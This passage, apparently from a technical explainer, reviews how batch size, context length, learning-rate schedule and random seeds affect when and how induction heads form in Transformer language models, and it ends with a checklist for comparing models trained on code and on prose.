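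| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million |

Suppose a researcher trains one model on code and another on news articles, both with a batch size of 16. The context is 1,024 tokens for code, because source files are long, and 256 for news, because the articles are short. According to the formula, the code model forms its induction head after 2,800 updates and the news model after 6,600, but the news model needs fewer tokens, 27 million against 46 million. With these context lengths, the formula would give the same differences if both models were trained on the same corpus.

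Counting updates and counting tokens give different results because an update on more tokens helps more, but less than proportionally. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. If two models have the same batch size and context length, both measures rank them in the same order.

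Using different settings and correcting for them with the formula would be risky. Some of its predictions are off by a third or more, and the observed times level off at large values. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 should reduce the number of updates by 40%, but it reduced them by only 16%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens no longer improve an update much.

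The learning-rate schedule may also contribute. Every training run used a billion tokens, which is only about 1,900 updates at a batch size of 512 and a context length of 1,024. With those settings, induction heads started to form about 43% of the way through the run, when the schedule had lowered the learning rate considerably. At a batch size of 16, they started to form after about 5% of the run.

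The formula doesn't show that the corpus is irrelevant to timing either. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models on CC-100, while the six Pythia models in the fit were trained on the Pile. The Pythia models were also the only ones that combined a batch size of 1,024 with a context length of 2,048. If the heavier repetition in the Pile made induction heads form sooner, the fitted effects of batch size and context length could include that difference.

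Training settings affect the strength of the heads as well as their timing. After the same billion tokens, models trained with larger batches had lower prefix-matching scores. Very short contexts inflate the score because a head has few positions to attend to. With a context of four tokens, a head that attends at random can reach 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that a score had to exceed 0.72 at a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16 to rule out chance at the 1% level.

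### The disagreement over context length

By this formula, longer contexts make induction heads form earlier. But Aoyama and colleagues point out that longer contexts delayed formation in the experiments in *The emergence of sparse attention*, where the model had to recall an item's partner from a list of pairs.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived such a delay mathematically. Their sequences consist of N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items, whose label the model must predict. Items and labels are random and new in every sequence. The model is a simplified two-layer attention-only Transformer in which three adjustable numbers are enough to describe the induction head. These develop in the same order as in Bietti and colleagues' proof:

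1. The output weight grows first. While attention is still uniform, the model can only output an average of the context, in which the correct label has a share of about 1/N. The gradient is proportional to 1/N, so this step takes time proportional to N.
2. Second-layer attention comes next. To find the right label, it needs a trace of the item at the label's position. The untrained first layer supplies only a weak trace, again of about 1/N. The gradient is therefore proportional to 1/N², and the time to N².
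3. First-layer attention to the previous token then develops quickly, because the other two parts already make it useful.

The total formation time grows with N², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples it. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, only the three numbers can change, and the queried item always belongs to the last pair. Training runs of the simplified model matched the predicted growth.

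Gibson and colleagues found a milder delay on Markov chains. For a sequence of N tokens, their theory gives a time proportional to N / log N if only the final prediction counts, and to N / (log N)² if every prediction counts. A longer chain contains more irrelevant tokens but also more matches, which probably explains why the time grows more slowly than in the task with pairs. The theory applies to plain gradient descent with one type of positional encoding, and results with more sophisticated optimisers and encodings departed from it.

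The results differ widely for a context eight times as long:

| Setting | Updates needed, relative to the shorter context |
|---|---|
| Item–label pairs | 64 times as many |
| Markov chains, 128 to 1,024 tokens, final prediction only | About 6 times |
| Markov chains, 128 to 1,024 tokens, every prediction | About 4 times |
| Language modelling, formula of Aoyama and colleagues | 0.28 times |

Aoyama and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of a longer context.

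Retrieval becomes harder because the relevant token has more competitors and may be further away. This delays formation and is the main effect in the recall task and in Muşat and colleagues' model.

**Repeated pairs.** Natural text repeats itself more in longer contexts. In the item–label task, the queried item has exactly one match regardless of sequence length, so longer sequences don't provide the benefit of extra repetition.

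**Tokens per update.** Using more tokens per update makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The derivation by Muşat and colleagues assumes that the model always follows the exact average gradient, so it includes no gradient noise.

Changing the batch size isolates the effect of the number of tokens per update, because it leaves the text in each context unchanged. Larger batches made the prefix-matching score start to rise after fewer updates but did not make the rise significantly steeper. Longer contexts made the rise start earlier and made it steeper. Selecting text with more repeated pairs had mainly affected the steepness, so Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier start with longer contexts to tokens per update and the steeper rise to repetition.

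The formula also predicts that doubling the context and halving the batch, which keeps the number of tokens per update constant, reduces the number of updates by 16%. Over this range, the benefit of extra repetition therefore seems to outweigh the added difficulty of retrieval. This is only a rough inference from the fitted exponents, and a direct test would vary context length at a constant number of tokens per update.

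Induction heads may start to form later again when contexts are very long. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this at the longest contexts in a series with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. They suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off, so the greater difficulty of retrieval outweighs them. They do not know whether this is the cause, or whether the same delay would appear in other settings.

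Retrieval can differ in difficulty between code and prose even when both use the same context length. A variable name may recur within a few tokens, while a person's name in an article may recur only after several paragraphs. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clustered repetition works like a shorter context. If code produces induction heads sooner, the cause could be shorter distances between repeats as well as more repeats. Both are properties of the data, but repetition frequency and reliability depend only on the number of repeats, not on the distance between them.

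### Variation between random seeds

Chance enters training through the random initial weights and the order of the data. Wang and colleagues trained their two-layer model four times with identical settings and different seeds:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

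In every run, the remaining heads seemed to be memorised n-gram heads. The same roles appeared in all runs, but different heads took them on, and the number of heads in each role varied. Head 1:1, for example, stores n-grams in run 1 and is an induction head in run 4. Comparing head 1:6 in a code model with head 1:6 in a prose model would therefore be meaningless. Some runs also skipped the third stage of development, in which the whole model's local learning coefficient falls.

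If the data have no effect and each run is equally likely to end with one induction head or two, a single code model and a single prose model will still differ in this number half the time. Four runs per corpus are still few. If all four code models had two induction heads and all four prose models had one, Fisher's exact test would give a 3% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone. If one of the prose models also had two, the probability would rise to 14%.

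The number of heads involved in a task also varies in larger models that perform about equally well. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines ten versions of Pythia-160m, a model with 144 heads, that differ only in their seeds. All ten are 91% to 99% accurate at identifying the indirect object, as in completing "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed the cup to" with "Anna". In two of the models, one head is enough to carry the answer. Four models need two heads, and three need three. For the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set the search found has five. For induction, the search found no sufficient set with fewer than twelve heads, so the number of heads with high scores may be a poor indicator of how well a model of this size copies.

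The timing of induction heads varies less. Across three seeds, the standard deviations Aoyama and colleagues report correspond to differences of about 2% to 16% in the number of updates. But for a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, their checkpoints at the relevant stage were 10 million tokens apart, about a fifth of the training needed for the heads to form, so the true variation could be larger.

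Chance can also have all-or-nothing effects, as in Gibson and colleagues' models near the threshold at which memorising and copying compete. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies a related competition in a simplified attention-only model that could solve a task with several different circuits. The initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each one. Two models with nearly identical initial weights on either side of a boundary can therefore learn different circuits from the same data.

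Starting the code model and the prose model from the same weights removes one source of random variation, but Fittschen and colleagues found that this does not ensure that a given head has the same role in both models.

Models trained with the same seed can still differ in their initial weights or data order. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) compares models with 10 and 32 heads. In an early version, one random number generator set the initial weights and then the order of the data. The larger model used more random numbers for its weights, so the two models saw their training data in different orders. Giving the data loader its own seed fixed the problem. A code model and a prose model with different vocabulary sizes could have a similar problem, because the size of the embedding matrix affects which random numbers set the attention heads' initial weights.

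### Checklist for comparing code with prose

- Use the same architecture for both corpora, including the positional encoding and the start token, and train a one-layer model on each as a control.
- Use one tokeniser for both, and check how it splits indentation and variable names.
- Keep the batch size, context length, optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same. Fill the contexts in the same way, because padding reduces the number of useful tokens per update.
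- Remove duplicate files and articles by the same rule.
- Save checkpoints often around the expected point of formation, and continue well beyond it, since induction heads can fade with longer training.
- Train several models per corpus, and more if the results vary. Set the seeds for the initial weights and the data order separately.
- Compare roles and total effects across the whole model, not heads with the same number. Test every model on the same random sequences and on held-out samples of both corpora.
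- Train a further set of models on code selected to match the prose in repetition frequency, repetition reliability and the distance between repeats. If the difference between code and prose disappears, repetition is the likely cause. If it remains, some other property of code is probably involved.
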